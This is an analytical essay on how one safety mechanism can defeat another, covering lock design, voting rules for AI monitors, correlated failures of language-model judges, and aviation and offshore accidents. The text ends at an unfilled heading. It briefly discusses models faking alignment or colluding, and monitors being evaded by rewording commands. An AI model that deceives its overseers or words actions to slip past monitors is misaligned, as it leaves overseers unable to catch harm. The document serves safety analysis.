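# When one safety mechanism defeats another in AI system design

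## What it means for one safeguard to defeat another

Sometimes one safeguard gets in the way of another. The standard small example is a door on an electric lock. Someone has to decide in advance whether the lock opens when the power fails, so that people inside can escape a fire, or stays locked, so that intruders stay out. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) surveys fourteen formal methods for analysing accidents and attacks together, and models this door in each method where possible. It calls the relation between the door's two purposes antagonism.

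Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have the same problem, but with more safeguards involved. A chatbot, or an AI agent that acts through software tools, may have trained refusals, filters, monitors, human checks, an off switch and privacy protections all at once. Any of these can itself cause harm by blocking another or hiding information the other needs.

A safeguard is any mechanism, technical or human, whose purpose is to prevent or limit a particular harm. The same mechanism can prevent one harm well and make another worse. A safeguard conflict occurs when one safeguard, whether it works or fails, makes another protective function weaker or unavailable. For example, a door lock that works as designed can block escape during a fire.

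A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. A locked door is normally harmless, but it can trap someone in a fire. Kolb and colleagues represent this with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a bad outcome back to the combinations of events that produce it. In their tree, a person is trapped only if "fire" and "locked" are both true. An unlocked door is also a hazard, because a burglar could get in. The door has to be either locked or unlocked, so one of the two hazards is always present.

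This complicates the idea of a safe state, the condition that designers want a system to enter when something goes wrong. For automated vehicles, engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state a vehicle enters when it cannot or should not continue. Which condition is safe can depend on the situation. Open Security Architecture's *SC-24 Fail in Known State* reproduces a US government security control on the subject, which leaves a blank for each organisation to name the state.

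The law on exit doors sets different safe states for different buildings. Under OSHA's *Design and Construction Requirements for Exit Routes*, the US workplace safety agency's guide to its rule, employees must be able to open an exit door from the inside at all times without keys, tools or special knowledge, and the door may not have any device that could restrict escape if the device fails. The rule itself, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), makes an exception for mental, penal and correctional facilities, which may lock exit doors from the inside if supervisors are continuously on duty and the employer has a plan for evacuating people in an emergency. In a prison, then, the safe state is locked, and the guards provide the override, which is an authorised way to set a safeguard aside in a defined emergency.

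### Two meanings of "fail-safe"

Engineers call a device fail-safe if it fails into the state least harmful to people, and fail-secure if it fails into the state that keeps intruders out. When the power goes out, a fail-safe lock unlocks and a fail-secure lock stays locked.

According to iDigHardware's *fail safe vs fail secure when and where* (2012), a guide to door hardware with later updates for the 2024 building codes, "fail safe" and "fail secure" typically describe only the outside of the door. Most electric locks of either type let people out at any time. With an electric strike, a powered catch in the door frame, the lever or push bar on the inside works the latch whatever position the catch is in. The magnetic lock is an exception. It is an electromagnet on the frame that grips a steel plate on the door, so it holds people in as well as out, and building codes require separate release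 devices for it. It exists only in a fail-safe version because it needs power to hold the door. The fire code NFPA 101, quoted in Security Sales & Integration's *Electric Locks Should Be Tied Into the Fire System*, also requires doors to unlock in the direction of escape when the locking part of an access system loses power.

If every lock were fail-safe, each power cut would open the building to anyone, and an intruder can be as dangerous to the occupants as a fire. Fire safety requirements can also conflict with each other. A fire door has to stay latched in a fire, so an electric strike on it must be fail-secure. But people who have fled into a stairwell may need to leave it on another floor, so the lock on the stair side has to release when the alarm sounds or the power fails. A fail-safe strike would let them out but leave the fire door unlatched. These two requirements are incompatible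 only when a single moving part has to meet both, so the solution in iDigHardware's guide is an electric lockset, in which a power cut frees the lever while the latch stays in place until somebody turns the lever.

In software, a check fails open if requests go through when it breaks or cannot decide, and fails closed if they stop. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, classes failing open as a weakness and contrasts it with "failing safe". One of its examples is a network switch, which normally sends each message only to its addressee. When an attacker overfills the switch's address table, the switch may fall back to sending every message to everyone, including eavesdroppers. Designers typically choose such a fallback because it keeps the network running.

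"Safe" in that entry means shut, as it does in a 1975 paper the MITRE entry cites, by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. One of their design principles for protecting information in computers is "fail-safe defaults", which means denying access unless some rule grants it. This is the opposite of a fail-safe door, which lets people through. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred to deny by default because people are more likely to notice the resulting mistakes. An error in a mechanism that grants permission tends to keep out somebody who should get in, and that person soon complains, whereas an error in a mechanism that excludes people tends to admit somebody who should stay out, and people may never find out. A wrong refusal is a false alarm, meaning that a safeguard acts when it should not, and a wrong admission is a miss, meaning that it does not act when it should.

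The argument works well for computer files, but it assumes that a person wrongly refused access can complain and wait for somebody to fix the fault. Someone behind a locked door in a fire can't wait, and neither can anyone else whose safety depends on the refused request.

"Fail-safe" still has two meanings, and Shirey (2007) gives both in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*. The first is a synonym for "fail-secure". The second is a way of ending a system's functions that prevents damage to data, property and life, even if the failure compromises security. Shirey calls these opposing design alternatives and warns writers of internet standards not to use the term without defining it. The *fail safe* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, gives only the second meaning. "Fail-open" and "fail-closed" are better terms for AI filters because neither implies that the result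 is safe.

### The safeguards of an AI system

Developers put safeguards into an AI system at several stages. The first is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline requests that look harmful. Another is a misuse filter, a classifier outside the model that sorts requests or outputs into acceptable and dangerous and blocks the dangerous ones. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes the two in sequence, with a model trained to refuse and filters on its inputs and outputs. "Refusal" covers both, because the person asking gets no answer either way and often cannot tell which mechanism was responsible. Developers also need to choose whether a request goes through or stops when the filter fails, for example if the classifier times out.

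Monitors watch what a system does and raise alerts. They need records to look for patterns that no single request reveals, such as a dangerous task split into many harmless-looking pieces. Some monitoring is built into the hardware, where it can verify which processes are running. Human confirmation requires an agent to wait for a person's approval before it takes a consequential step, such as making a payment or deleting data. This safeguard depends on having someone available with enough time and information to judge.

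*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) lists emergency shutdown among the protective mechanisms for AI and compares it to a building's sprinklers. The comparison is imperfect because an off switch, unlike a sprinkler, works by stopping everything the system was doing, and some of that may have been protecting people.

Privacy protections limit what a system stores or reveals about people. They include deleting logs, stripping names from records, and training the model in ways that make it hard to recover any one person's data from it.

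The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that technical safeguards do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts, and that preventing some outcomes may therefore require "defence-in-depth", the layering of several safeguards. If each safeguard would be sufficient by itself, harm occurs only when all of them fail, so adding layers can dramatically reduce the probability of failure, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues. The familiar objection is common-cause failure, in which one event or shared weakness disables several safeguards together. A safeguard conflict is a different objection, because the added safeguard itself weakens the others.

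When two safeguards conflict, switching one off makes another protection stronger. This is contrary to the usual expectation, which *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) states in one of its hypotheses. The paper tests a set of safety layers for AI in business software. The hypothesis, fixed before data collection, is that disabling a layer will increase the failure that layer targets and may leave the failures that other layers target unchanged.

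It is hard to say how often one AI safeguard defeats another, because few people have looked. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of the separate research literatures on AI ethics and AI safety, calls for systematic studies of how safeguards from the two fields interact and who bears the harm. It cites a few known cases, including a finding that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models have biased the models' predictions against marginalised groups.

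### Four kinds of conflict

Two protective measures can conflict, be independent, or help each other, or one can require the other. Sometimes one measure helps so much that another becomes unnecessary. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess, 2018) gives the example of a system that already signs its messages against tampering. The system needs no separate check for accidental corruption because the signature catches that too. Measures can conflict in four ways, or in a mixture of them.

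Two safeguards can issue contradictory commands. For example, a warehouse robot's collision guard might command it to stand still while its fire routine commands it to move out of the exit it is blocking. If nobody has written a rule for which command takes priority, the outcome may depend on something arbitrary, such as which command arrived last.

One safeguard can block an action that another needs. For example, an agent that detects a gas leak might need a supervisor's approval before sending any message, including the one that would warn the supervisor. Kolb and colleagues mention a more everyday example, the password that protects patients' medical data but hinders staff in an emergency. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) works through a case in which a server has gone down. The safety engineers want to log in remotely and correct a faulty setting,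 but the security response to the same incident rules out remote access, which makes the repair impossible. The paper observes that such conflicts appear almost exclusively in what people and systems do after the warning has gone off, and that a diagram of how the failure arises does not contain them.

One safeguard can defeat another by using up a resource they both depend on. A company might send its agents' approval requests and its monitor's alerts to the same reviewer, who spends the night approving routine purchases while an alert sits unread. Each safeguard would pass a test on its own, because the reviewer could give it full attention. The shared resource could also be computing time, a network connection or a battery.

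Finally, one safeguard can remove information that another needs. For example, if a privacy tool strips account names from the logs, the misuse monitor can no longer link forty suspicious requests to one customer. This kind of conflict is probably the hardest to notice while it is happening. Contradictory commands make a robot behave oddly, but a monitor that lacks the right data produces the same output as it would if there were no misuse.

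### What does not count

A safeguard does not defeat another just by making a system slower or less convenient to use. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* hypothesizes that, with all the protections on, routine tasks should go modestly slower and take more turns of interaction because of validation, permission filtering and confirmation steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names a potential trade-off between stronger safeguards and a system's performance or usefulness. These are real drawbacks, and a developer may reasonably refuse to accept them, but speed and convenience are protective functions only when somebody's safety depends on them. A thirty-second wait for approval is just an inconvenience when an agent is ordering printer paper, but it conflicts with a protective function when the agent is trying to close a leaking valve.

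The same test separates false alarms that defeat another safeguard from those that don't. When a misuse filter blocks a novelist's murder scene, the mistake is irritating but weakens no protection. If the filter blocks a parent asking what to do after a child has swallowed bleach, it cuts off help that would have limited an injury.

Whether two safeguards conflict can depend on the resources available. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* cites a mathematical proof by Ghazi and colleagues that learning that is both robust and private is harder than learning that is only one of the two. ("Robust" means roughly that corrupted or hostile data do little damage.) If a developer can meet the extra difficulty with more data or computing, the system can keep both protections. If the data and computing are fixed, more privacy means less robustness, or the reverse, and the two protections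 conflict.

A case also doesn't count if a person gets around a safeguard and no other safeguard caused the failure. Examples are an attacker who words a request so cleverly that a model answers what it should have refused, and a worker who wedges open a door because the badge reader is slow.

Kolb and colleagues describe an intruder who sets off a fire alarm to release a fire safety lock, as an example of how attackers exploit safety mechanisms. This case tests the boundary because it involves an attacker, but the conflict between the alarm and the lock exists without one. A real fire would open the same door to any burglar who happened to be passing, so the intruder only chooses when the conflict occurs.

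## What calculation says about adding safeguards

Suppose a company has a monitor on its AI agent that misses 5% of dangerous actions and raises a false alarm on 2% of harmless ones. The company adds a second monitor with the same error rates. It then has to decide what the system should do when only one monitor raises an alarm.

### Voting rules

We assume for now that the monitors err independently, so a miss by one does not change the chance of a miss by the other.

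If either alarm stops the system, a dangerous action gets through only when both monitors miss it, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. A harmless action gets through when neither monitor raises an alarm, which happens 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.04% of the time, so the system wrongly stops the other 3.96%. Compared with using one monitor, using two cuts misses to a twentieth and almost doubles false alarms.

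If both monitors must agree before the system stops, it misses more dangers but raises fewer false alarms than either monitor would alone. The system catches a danger only when both monitors catch it (0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%), so it misses 9.75%. The false alarm rate falls to 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%.

With a third monitor, the company can require any two of the three to agree. A danger then gets through if exactly two monitors miss it, which can happen in three ways (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.7125%), or if all three miss it (0.05³ = 0.0125%), for a total of 0.725%. The same calculation with 2% in place of 5% gives a false alarm rate of 0.118%. Both error rates are lower than a single monitor's, which explains some of the rule's appeal to engineers.

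The process industries call these arrangements one-out-of-two (1oo2), two-out-of-two (2oo2) and two-out-of-three (2oo3), and call a shutdown caused by a false alarm a spurious trip. Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) recommends that designers choose an arrangement based on how the equipment fails, how much safety they need, and the frequency and consequences of spurious trips.

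### Misses with a common cause

The monitors may not be independent. If a fifth of each monitor's misses come from a cause that makes both miss, such as a gap in their training data, each monitor's 5% miss rate consists of 1% that they share and 4% of its own. Under the "either one" rule, the probability that both miss a danger is then about 1% + (4% × 4%) = 1.16%, more than four times the 0.25% for independent monitors. The shared cause accounts for most of this probability. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, notes more generally that even a comparatively small common cause can dominate the probability that two protection barriers fail together.

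| Rule | Misses, independent | Misses, a fifth shared | False alarms, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| Either of two | 0.25% | 1.16% | 3.96% |
| Both of two | 9.75% | 8.84% | 0.04% |
| Two of three | 0.725% | 1.47% | 0.118% |

Shared misses slightly help the "both must agree" rule, because the monitors' misses fall on fewer separate cases. The safety consultancy exida notes this in a technical answer and adds that shared false alarms hurt the rule. If the monitors share a fifth of their false alarms, the rule wrongly stops about 0.43% of harmless actions, ten times as many as before.

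Adding monitors does little to prevent failures that have a shared cause. A system that any one of its monitors can stop would still miss just over 1% of dangers, whether it had three monitors or ten. But if ten monitors raised false alarms independently, they would together stop 18% of harmless actions. Jones (2025) states in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA presentation, that no amount of redundancy can bring the probability of failure below that of the common cause, and that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures.

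A fifth is at the high end for industrial equipment, but plausible. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*. They suggested shares ranging from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers. An earlier industry handbook had assumed 5% to 7%.

For AI monitors, the share of failures in common may be much higher. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested several safeguards on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which they should have blocked. Some of the safeguards were language models that read and judged each proposed action. Two of these judges each missed 59 of the 560 actions (10.5%). If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 1.1% of the actions, but both missed the same 29, or 5.2%. Using a second judge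 from a different company gave no clear advantage.

Pairing a judge with a different kind of mechanism worked better. Yang's stack also had 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of an action. The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions. If the rules and one of the judges failed independently, both would miss the same action 1.4% of the time, and the measured figure was 1.3%. Yang says this does not establish independence. The rules also missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a set about cloud computing, a subject they did not cover. A second layer that misses about half of the dangerous actions adds little, even if it is independent.

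Improving one safeguard may not improve the combination. When Yang added rules for cloud systems, the rule layer's own miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that three judges together had let through.

The "common cause" in these results can be the difficulty of the cases themselves rather than a shared component. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a 1980s experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers independently write the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The paper also reports that a repetition with 48 AI-written versions found substantial common failure. Yang's estimates of how much of the judges' overlap came from difficulty ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

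Correlated errors also weaken majority votes. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation *r*, the panel is worth about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven model families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Those nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth only 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. The models were answering language questions rather than looking for dangers, so the exact figures may not carry over to monitors, but a company should not treat a unanimous panel as nine separate confirmations.

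### When to block

Whether a 3.96% false alarm rate is acceptable depends on what happens to the people whose harmless requests the system blocks.

Let *p* be the probability that a request is dangerous, *B* the harm of blocking a harmless request and *A* the harm of allowing a dangerous one. Blocking does harm only if the request was harmless, so its expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *B*. Allowing has an expected harm of *p* × *A*. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule for classifiers, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Here that means blocking when *p* × *A* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*, or, rearranged, when

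*p* > *B* / (*B* + *A*).

With harms of 1 for blocking and 100 for allowing, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. Suppose an emergency raises the harm of blocking to 50, because people now need the answers to stay safe. The threshold becomes 50/150, or about 33%. If a request has a 10% chance of being dangerous, the system should block it on an ordinary day and allow it in the emergency.

The formula assumes that blocking a truly dangerous request does no harm. But stopping can hurt people even when the alarm is right, for example if shutting down an agent also shuts down the ventilation it controls. In that case, the system should stop only when *p* × *A* exceeds *B* itself, and the emergency threshold rises to 50%.

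To use a threshold, the company also needs to know how likely danger is after an alarm, which depends heavily on how rare dangerous requests are. Suppose 100 in every 100,000 requests are dangerous, and a monitor catches 95 of them but also raises 1,998 false alarms. An alarm then means a 4.5% chance of danger, which is above the ordinary threshold but far below the emergency one. A system that blocks on every alarm therefore makes the right choice on ordinary days but the wrong one in an emergency, even though the monitor is the same.

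The total harm per 100,000 requests, rounded here, depends heavily on the setting. The calculation assumes that the monitors are independent, and in the emergency column each wrongly blocked request adds 50 to the total.

| Rule | Ordinary day | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| One monitor | 2,500 | 100,000 |
| Either of two | 4,000 | 198,000 |
| Both of two | 1,000 | 3,000 |
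| Two of three | 190 | 6,000 |

In this emergency, using a single monitor causes ten times as much harm as using none. A real emergency would probably affect only some users, which would lower that figure. The table also shows that on ordinary days, adding a second monitor under the "either one" rule raises total harm from 2,500 to 4,000. The extra false alarms do more harm than the extra catches prevent whenever fewer than about one request in 240 is dangerous.

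The two-of-three rule is best on ordinary days, and the "both must agree" rule is best in the emergency. The emergency result depends on the monitors being independent. If two independent monitors both flag a request, there is a 69% chance that it is dangerous, and the system should block it even in the emergency. If the monitors share a fifth of their false alarms, about 425 harmless requests set off both monitors instead of 40. The chance of danger falls to about 18%, and the system should let the request through.

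### Safeguards that change the system around them

These calculations all treat a monitor's error rates as fixed, whatever else is in the system. But the sociologist Charles Perrow and the political scientist Scott Sagan both argued that adding a safeguard changes how the rest of the system behaves.

Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some systems are interactively complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways nobody can fully foresee. Some are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another too quickly for people to understand and intervene. In his theory, accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems with both properties. Adding a safety device doesn't solve this, because the device is another part that can interact with the others.

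In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) accept much of what Perrow wrote about redundancy. They give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had two rubber O-ring seals at the joint that failed. The failure of the primary seal caused the secondary one to fail. Having two seals had also convinced managers that the shuttle would survive a cold-weather launch even if the primary seal failed.

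In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) applied similar reasoning to guards at nuclear sites. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to add more guards. Sagan warned that this could increase the risk it was meant to reduce, in three ways. An added guard can create a shared cause of failure, for example if the guard is working for the attackers. Guards may also each expect someone else to deal with a problem. And managers who feel better protected may take more risks.

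The monitor example shows roughly how strong these effects would have to be to cancel the benefit of a second safeguard. Two human reviewers could take the place of the monitors, with either able to stop the system. If each becomes careless because the other is there, the pair does worse than one attentive reviewer only when their individual miss rates rise from 5% to above 22.4%, the square root of 5%. Bolder operation would have to expose the system to twenty times as many dangers to cancel the benefit of a second, independent reviewer, but a little over four times as many would be enough if the two reviewers share a fifth of their misses. Shared causes of failure therefore make both carelessness and bolder operation more dangerous.

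Nobody knows how much adding guards reduces each guard's effectiveness in practice. Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), a reply to Sagan, showed that Sagan's curve depends on his assumption about this reduction. Sagan started each guard at 75% effectiveness and subtracted 15 percentage points for every guard added, so a force of six is useless. Bunn instead multiplied by 0.85 for every guard added, and total effectiveness no longer collapsed. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rose to almost 100% and stayed there.

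Bunn also named ways that adding guards can improve security. Guards who expect to win are less likely to run away, and a larger force can require two people to be present for any critical task. A single traitor who would be a serious problem among five defenders may hardly matter among twenty. Bunn proposed collecting data from exercises with mock attackers.

Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, judged that redundancy, as Sagan discussed it, has little relevance to nuclear security. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a generic security force and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. The simulation can show that Sagan's mechanisms are coherent, but its rules came from his hypotheses, so it is not evidence that real guards behave this way.

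Researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick replied to Perrow by studying organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They credited these "high reliability organisations" with technical expertise, constant attention to small problems, and a willingness to let front-line workers make decisions in a crisis. They also saw redundancy working on carriers, where at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft.

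Leveson and colleagues think both sides argued from badly chosen categories. Perrow classed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, but no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. He put manufacturing among the simpler systems, though oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Perrow admitted he might have inferred how tightly coupled a system was from a rough idea of how often it failed, which would make the argument circular.

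They also object that Perrow treated safety improvements as if they all added complexity. Engineers can instead replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, or separate parts so that a fault in one does not spread. Leveson considers redundancy and added protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. She prefers to analyse hazards at the level of the whole system.

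This criticism also applies to the optimists. La Porte noted that even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can abort a landing. Leveson and colleagues explain that this works because the airspace around a carrier is usually almost empty, so aborting is nearly always safe. At a busy airport, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Aborting there reduces one hazard but increases another, and the pilot lacks the information to know which is greater. I would call the airport case a safeguard conflict in the full sense, and a low miss rate would not prevent it.

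### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* examines shared causes of failure among alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make an AI system pursue the goals they intend. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai begin with ten techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 10%. If a fifth of each technique's failures were shared by all ten, the chance would be about 2%.

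Dung and Mai then compared seven real techniques:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings
- the same method with ratings from another AI
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model
- debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge
- representation engineering, which finds and alters patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty
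- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals
- iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs and trains a stronger one on the results

They checked each technique against seven failure modes, which are conditions that give it a non-negligible chance of failing. Developers may not accept the expense or the loss of performance. Capabilities may jump suddenly. Models may pretend early in training to share human goals, or collude with each other. Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, may make a model misbehave broadly. Judging an answer may be no easier than producing one. A model may also generalise from its safety training in dangerous ways.

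Dung and Mai judged how much the techniques' failure modes overlap by reasoning from the literature, not by experiment, and call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". In their table, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same failure modes, and human feedback has all of them except collusion. These three are the easiest to add to current models, but a developer who layered them would get much less protection than three independent layers would give. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. All the techniques except Scientist AI are vulnerable to dangerous generalisation.

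Dung and Mai favour layering several techniques over searching for one perfect technique, but they want researchers to prefer techniques that fail in different conditions, even over somewhat more reliable ones that fail together. They also warn that some techniques may be incompatible. For instance, debate and iterated amplification assume that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, whereas developers today mostly add alignment afterwards.

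Individual cells of the table deserve caution. The table lists iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but the text says the technique may be prone to both. The ticks and crosses also don't show how likely a failure is. Two techniques may both be vulnerable to deception but fail on different occasions, or they may share only one listed weakness and both fail from it every time.

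### What the models need from measurement

Reliability engineers have long known that such calculations can easily make a design look better than it is. SINTEF's *PDS Method Handbook* (2010), a guide for the oil and gas industry, warns that uncritical analysis can produce extremely good but highly unrealistic figures. It reports that manufacturers' predicted failure rates were often a tenth or less of the rates operators had seen. For AI, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that everyone recommends layers of safeguards but nobody says how much a layer is worth.

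To be 95% confident that two monitors together miss no more than 0.25% of dangerous cases, a company would have to test them on about 1,200 such cases and find none that both missed. Even then, the result would hold only for dangers like those in the test. The actions in Yang's study did not come from attackers who adapt to the safeguards, and somebody who has studied the fixed rules could word a dangerous command so that none of the 174 catches it.

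The error rates can also be unstable. Yang collected verdicts from one judge model twice, under different conditions, and the records list the same version both times. The model raised false alarms on 6 of 379 harmless actions in one collection and 76 in the other. Another judge often referred actions to human review instead of deciding. It missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if referrals count as catches, and 9.8% if they don't. Yang had no data on human reviewers, so it is unclear which figure is closer to a working system's miss rate.

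A voting formula takes each monitor's miss rate as given. It has no term for the effect of another safeguard on that rate, such as a privacy filter that deletes the records a monitor reads or a second alarm that distracts its reviewer. Finding that effect requires measuring the monitor's miss rate with the other safeguard on and off, as experiments that combine defences on one model do.

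## What accident investigations found before AI

Accident investigators can often use flight recorders, control-room logs and survivors' testimony to reconstruct how one safeguard defeated another, sometimes to the second. They can't repeat the accident with one safeguard switched off to see what would have changed. Together, five well-documented accidents include all four kinds of conflict: contradictory commands, a blocked action, a resource needed for two purposes, and missing information.

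### Opposite orders at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 with 60 passengers were flying at the same height on crossing courses over southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. As a backup, each aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance computer. When two aircraft with TCAS come too close, their computers coordinate so that one crew receives an advisory to climb and the other to descend.

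*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), gives the timing of the collision. The controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew at 21:34:49 to descend quickly. Seven seconds later, as he was finishing the instruction, TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew descended. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official role on the flight said that TCAS was advising a climb, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew kept descending. The controller then repeated his order and warned them of traffic on their right, although the Boeing was on their left. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the TCAS advisory, and all 71 people on board died.

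In this conflict, the commands contradicted each other, and either one alone would probably have prevented the collision. The Tupolev was about 1,100 feet below its original height when it hit the Boeing. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed beneath it.

The Tupolev's crew had no clear rule for choosing between TCAS and the controller. The aircraft's operations manual described keeping a lookout and obeying the controller as the most important ways to avoid a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument. European guidance from 1998 told pilots to follow TCAS if the two disagreed. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, but also told pilots to follow it when it contradicted the controller. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, warned against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to an advisory, but its procedures left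 captains free to use their best judgement. BFU listed these incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes of the accident.

The controller didn't know he was contradicting a TCAS advisory, because TCAS displayed its advisories only in the cockpits. ICAO's procedures told controllers not to redirect an aircraft once its pilot had reported a TCAS manoeuvre. The Boeing's crew made that report 13 seconds before the collision. The Tupolev's crew had no TCAS manoeuvre to report because it was not following its advisory.

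ICAO has since ranked TCAS advisories above controllers' instructions, according to Code7700, a website for pilots. FlightGlobal quotes BFU's reasoning that the design of TCAS allows only one procedure after an advisory, which is to follow it. Each computer's advice is safe only if the other crew also follows its own advisory. BFU also asked ICAO to start work on sending TCAS advisories to controllers automatically, in Safety Recommendation 08/2004, which pilots discussed in the forum thread *Sky-crashGuide report released* (2004).

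The BFU also criticised the Swiss air navigation company for tolerating for years a night-time practice in which one controller worked while the other rested. A second controller might have noticed the danger early enough to make a TCAS advisory unnecessary.

### Safeguards that blocked a rescue

On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit during the cruise. Half a minute later, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The captain was unable to get back in, and the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps about ten minutes after the descent began, killing all 150 people on board.

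BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the French investigators' final report, explains how the cockpit door worked. Normally, someone outside typed a code, which sounded a buzzer, and a pilot unlocked the door. If the pilots seemed incapacitated, the cabin crew could type an emergency code instead. The buzzer then sounded for 15 seconds and, if nobody in the cockpit responded, the door unlocked for five seconds. But a pilot could move a switch to "lock", which cancelled any request and disabled the keypad for five minutes, so a hijacker who had learned the emergency code would be unable to enter.

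The recorders captured one ordinary request for entry about four minutes after the captain left. They then picked up calls on the intercom, knocking and finally violent blows on the door. The door, built to withstand gunfire and grenade fragments, held for the six and a half minutes between that request and the crash.

Regulators had required reinforced cockpit doors after the hijackings of 11 September 2001. At the time, a US team of aircraft designers, airline operators, pilots and flight attendants judged the safety risks of a stronger door to be small compared with the risk of an intruder. The emergency code was meant for reaching pilots who had collapsed. According to BEA, neither the original rules nor the later refinements fully considered a threat from inside the cockpit.

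Within three days of the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, or take equivalent measures, so that a flight attendant would enter whenever a pilot left. A German task force recommended no short-term changes to the cockpit door lock. Lufthansa and its subsidiaries, including Germanwings, dropped the two-person rule in 2017.

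The accident also involved a conflict between medical confidentiality and pilot licensing. In the weeks before the crash, a doctor diagnosed a possible psychosis in the co-pilot and recommended hospital treatment, and a psychiatrist prescribed antidepressants. Neither told the aviation authorities. Confidentiality protects patients and encourages them to seek help, but here it kept the authorities from learning the fact that would have grounded the pilot. Under German law, doctors who broke confidentiality faced up to a year in prison. The law made a general exception for averting imminent danger but did not define "imminent danger". The co-pilot was also supposed to report his own illness, but he had strong financial reasons not to. BEA recommended clearer rules on when doctors should report, and better protection for pilots who lose their income because they are unfit to fly.

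On Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, a precaution to protect divers kept the fire pumps from starting automatically. The pumps drew in seawater, which could endanger divers working near the intake, so the operators had set the diesel pumps to manual start. In that mode, somebody had to operate a switch beside each pump, according to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*. On 6 July 1988, an explosion and fire led the crew to abandon the control room, and the fires spread while the automatic system was out of service. The disaster killed 167 men, according to the energy secretary's statement in Hansard (1990).

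The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Piper Alpha case history* notes that this protection for divers went beyond company policy and that a 1983 fire protection audit had recommended ending the practice. The Loss Prevention Bulletin, an engineering journal, lists the pumps as a case of putting personal safety over process safety, the prevention of fires and explosions that threaten a whole plant.

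It is unclear how many lives automatic pumps would have saved. Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that scale would have blocked many of the spray heads even if the water system had come on (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990). Protecting divers did conflict with fighting fires, but the blocked spray heads were a separate maintenance failure that might have produced much the same result. The government and industry accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations on offshore safety, according to FABIG, an industry group on fire and explosion hazards.

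### The switches on Ethiopian Airlines 302

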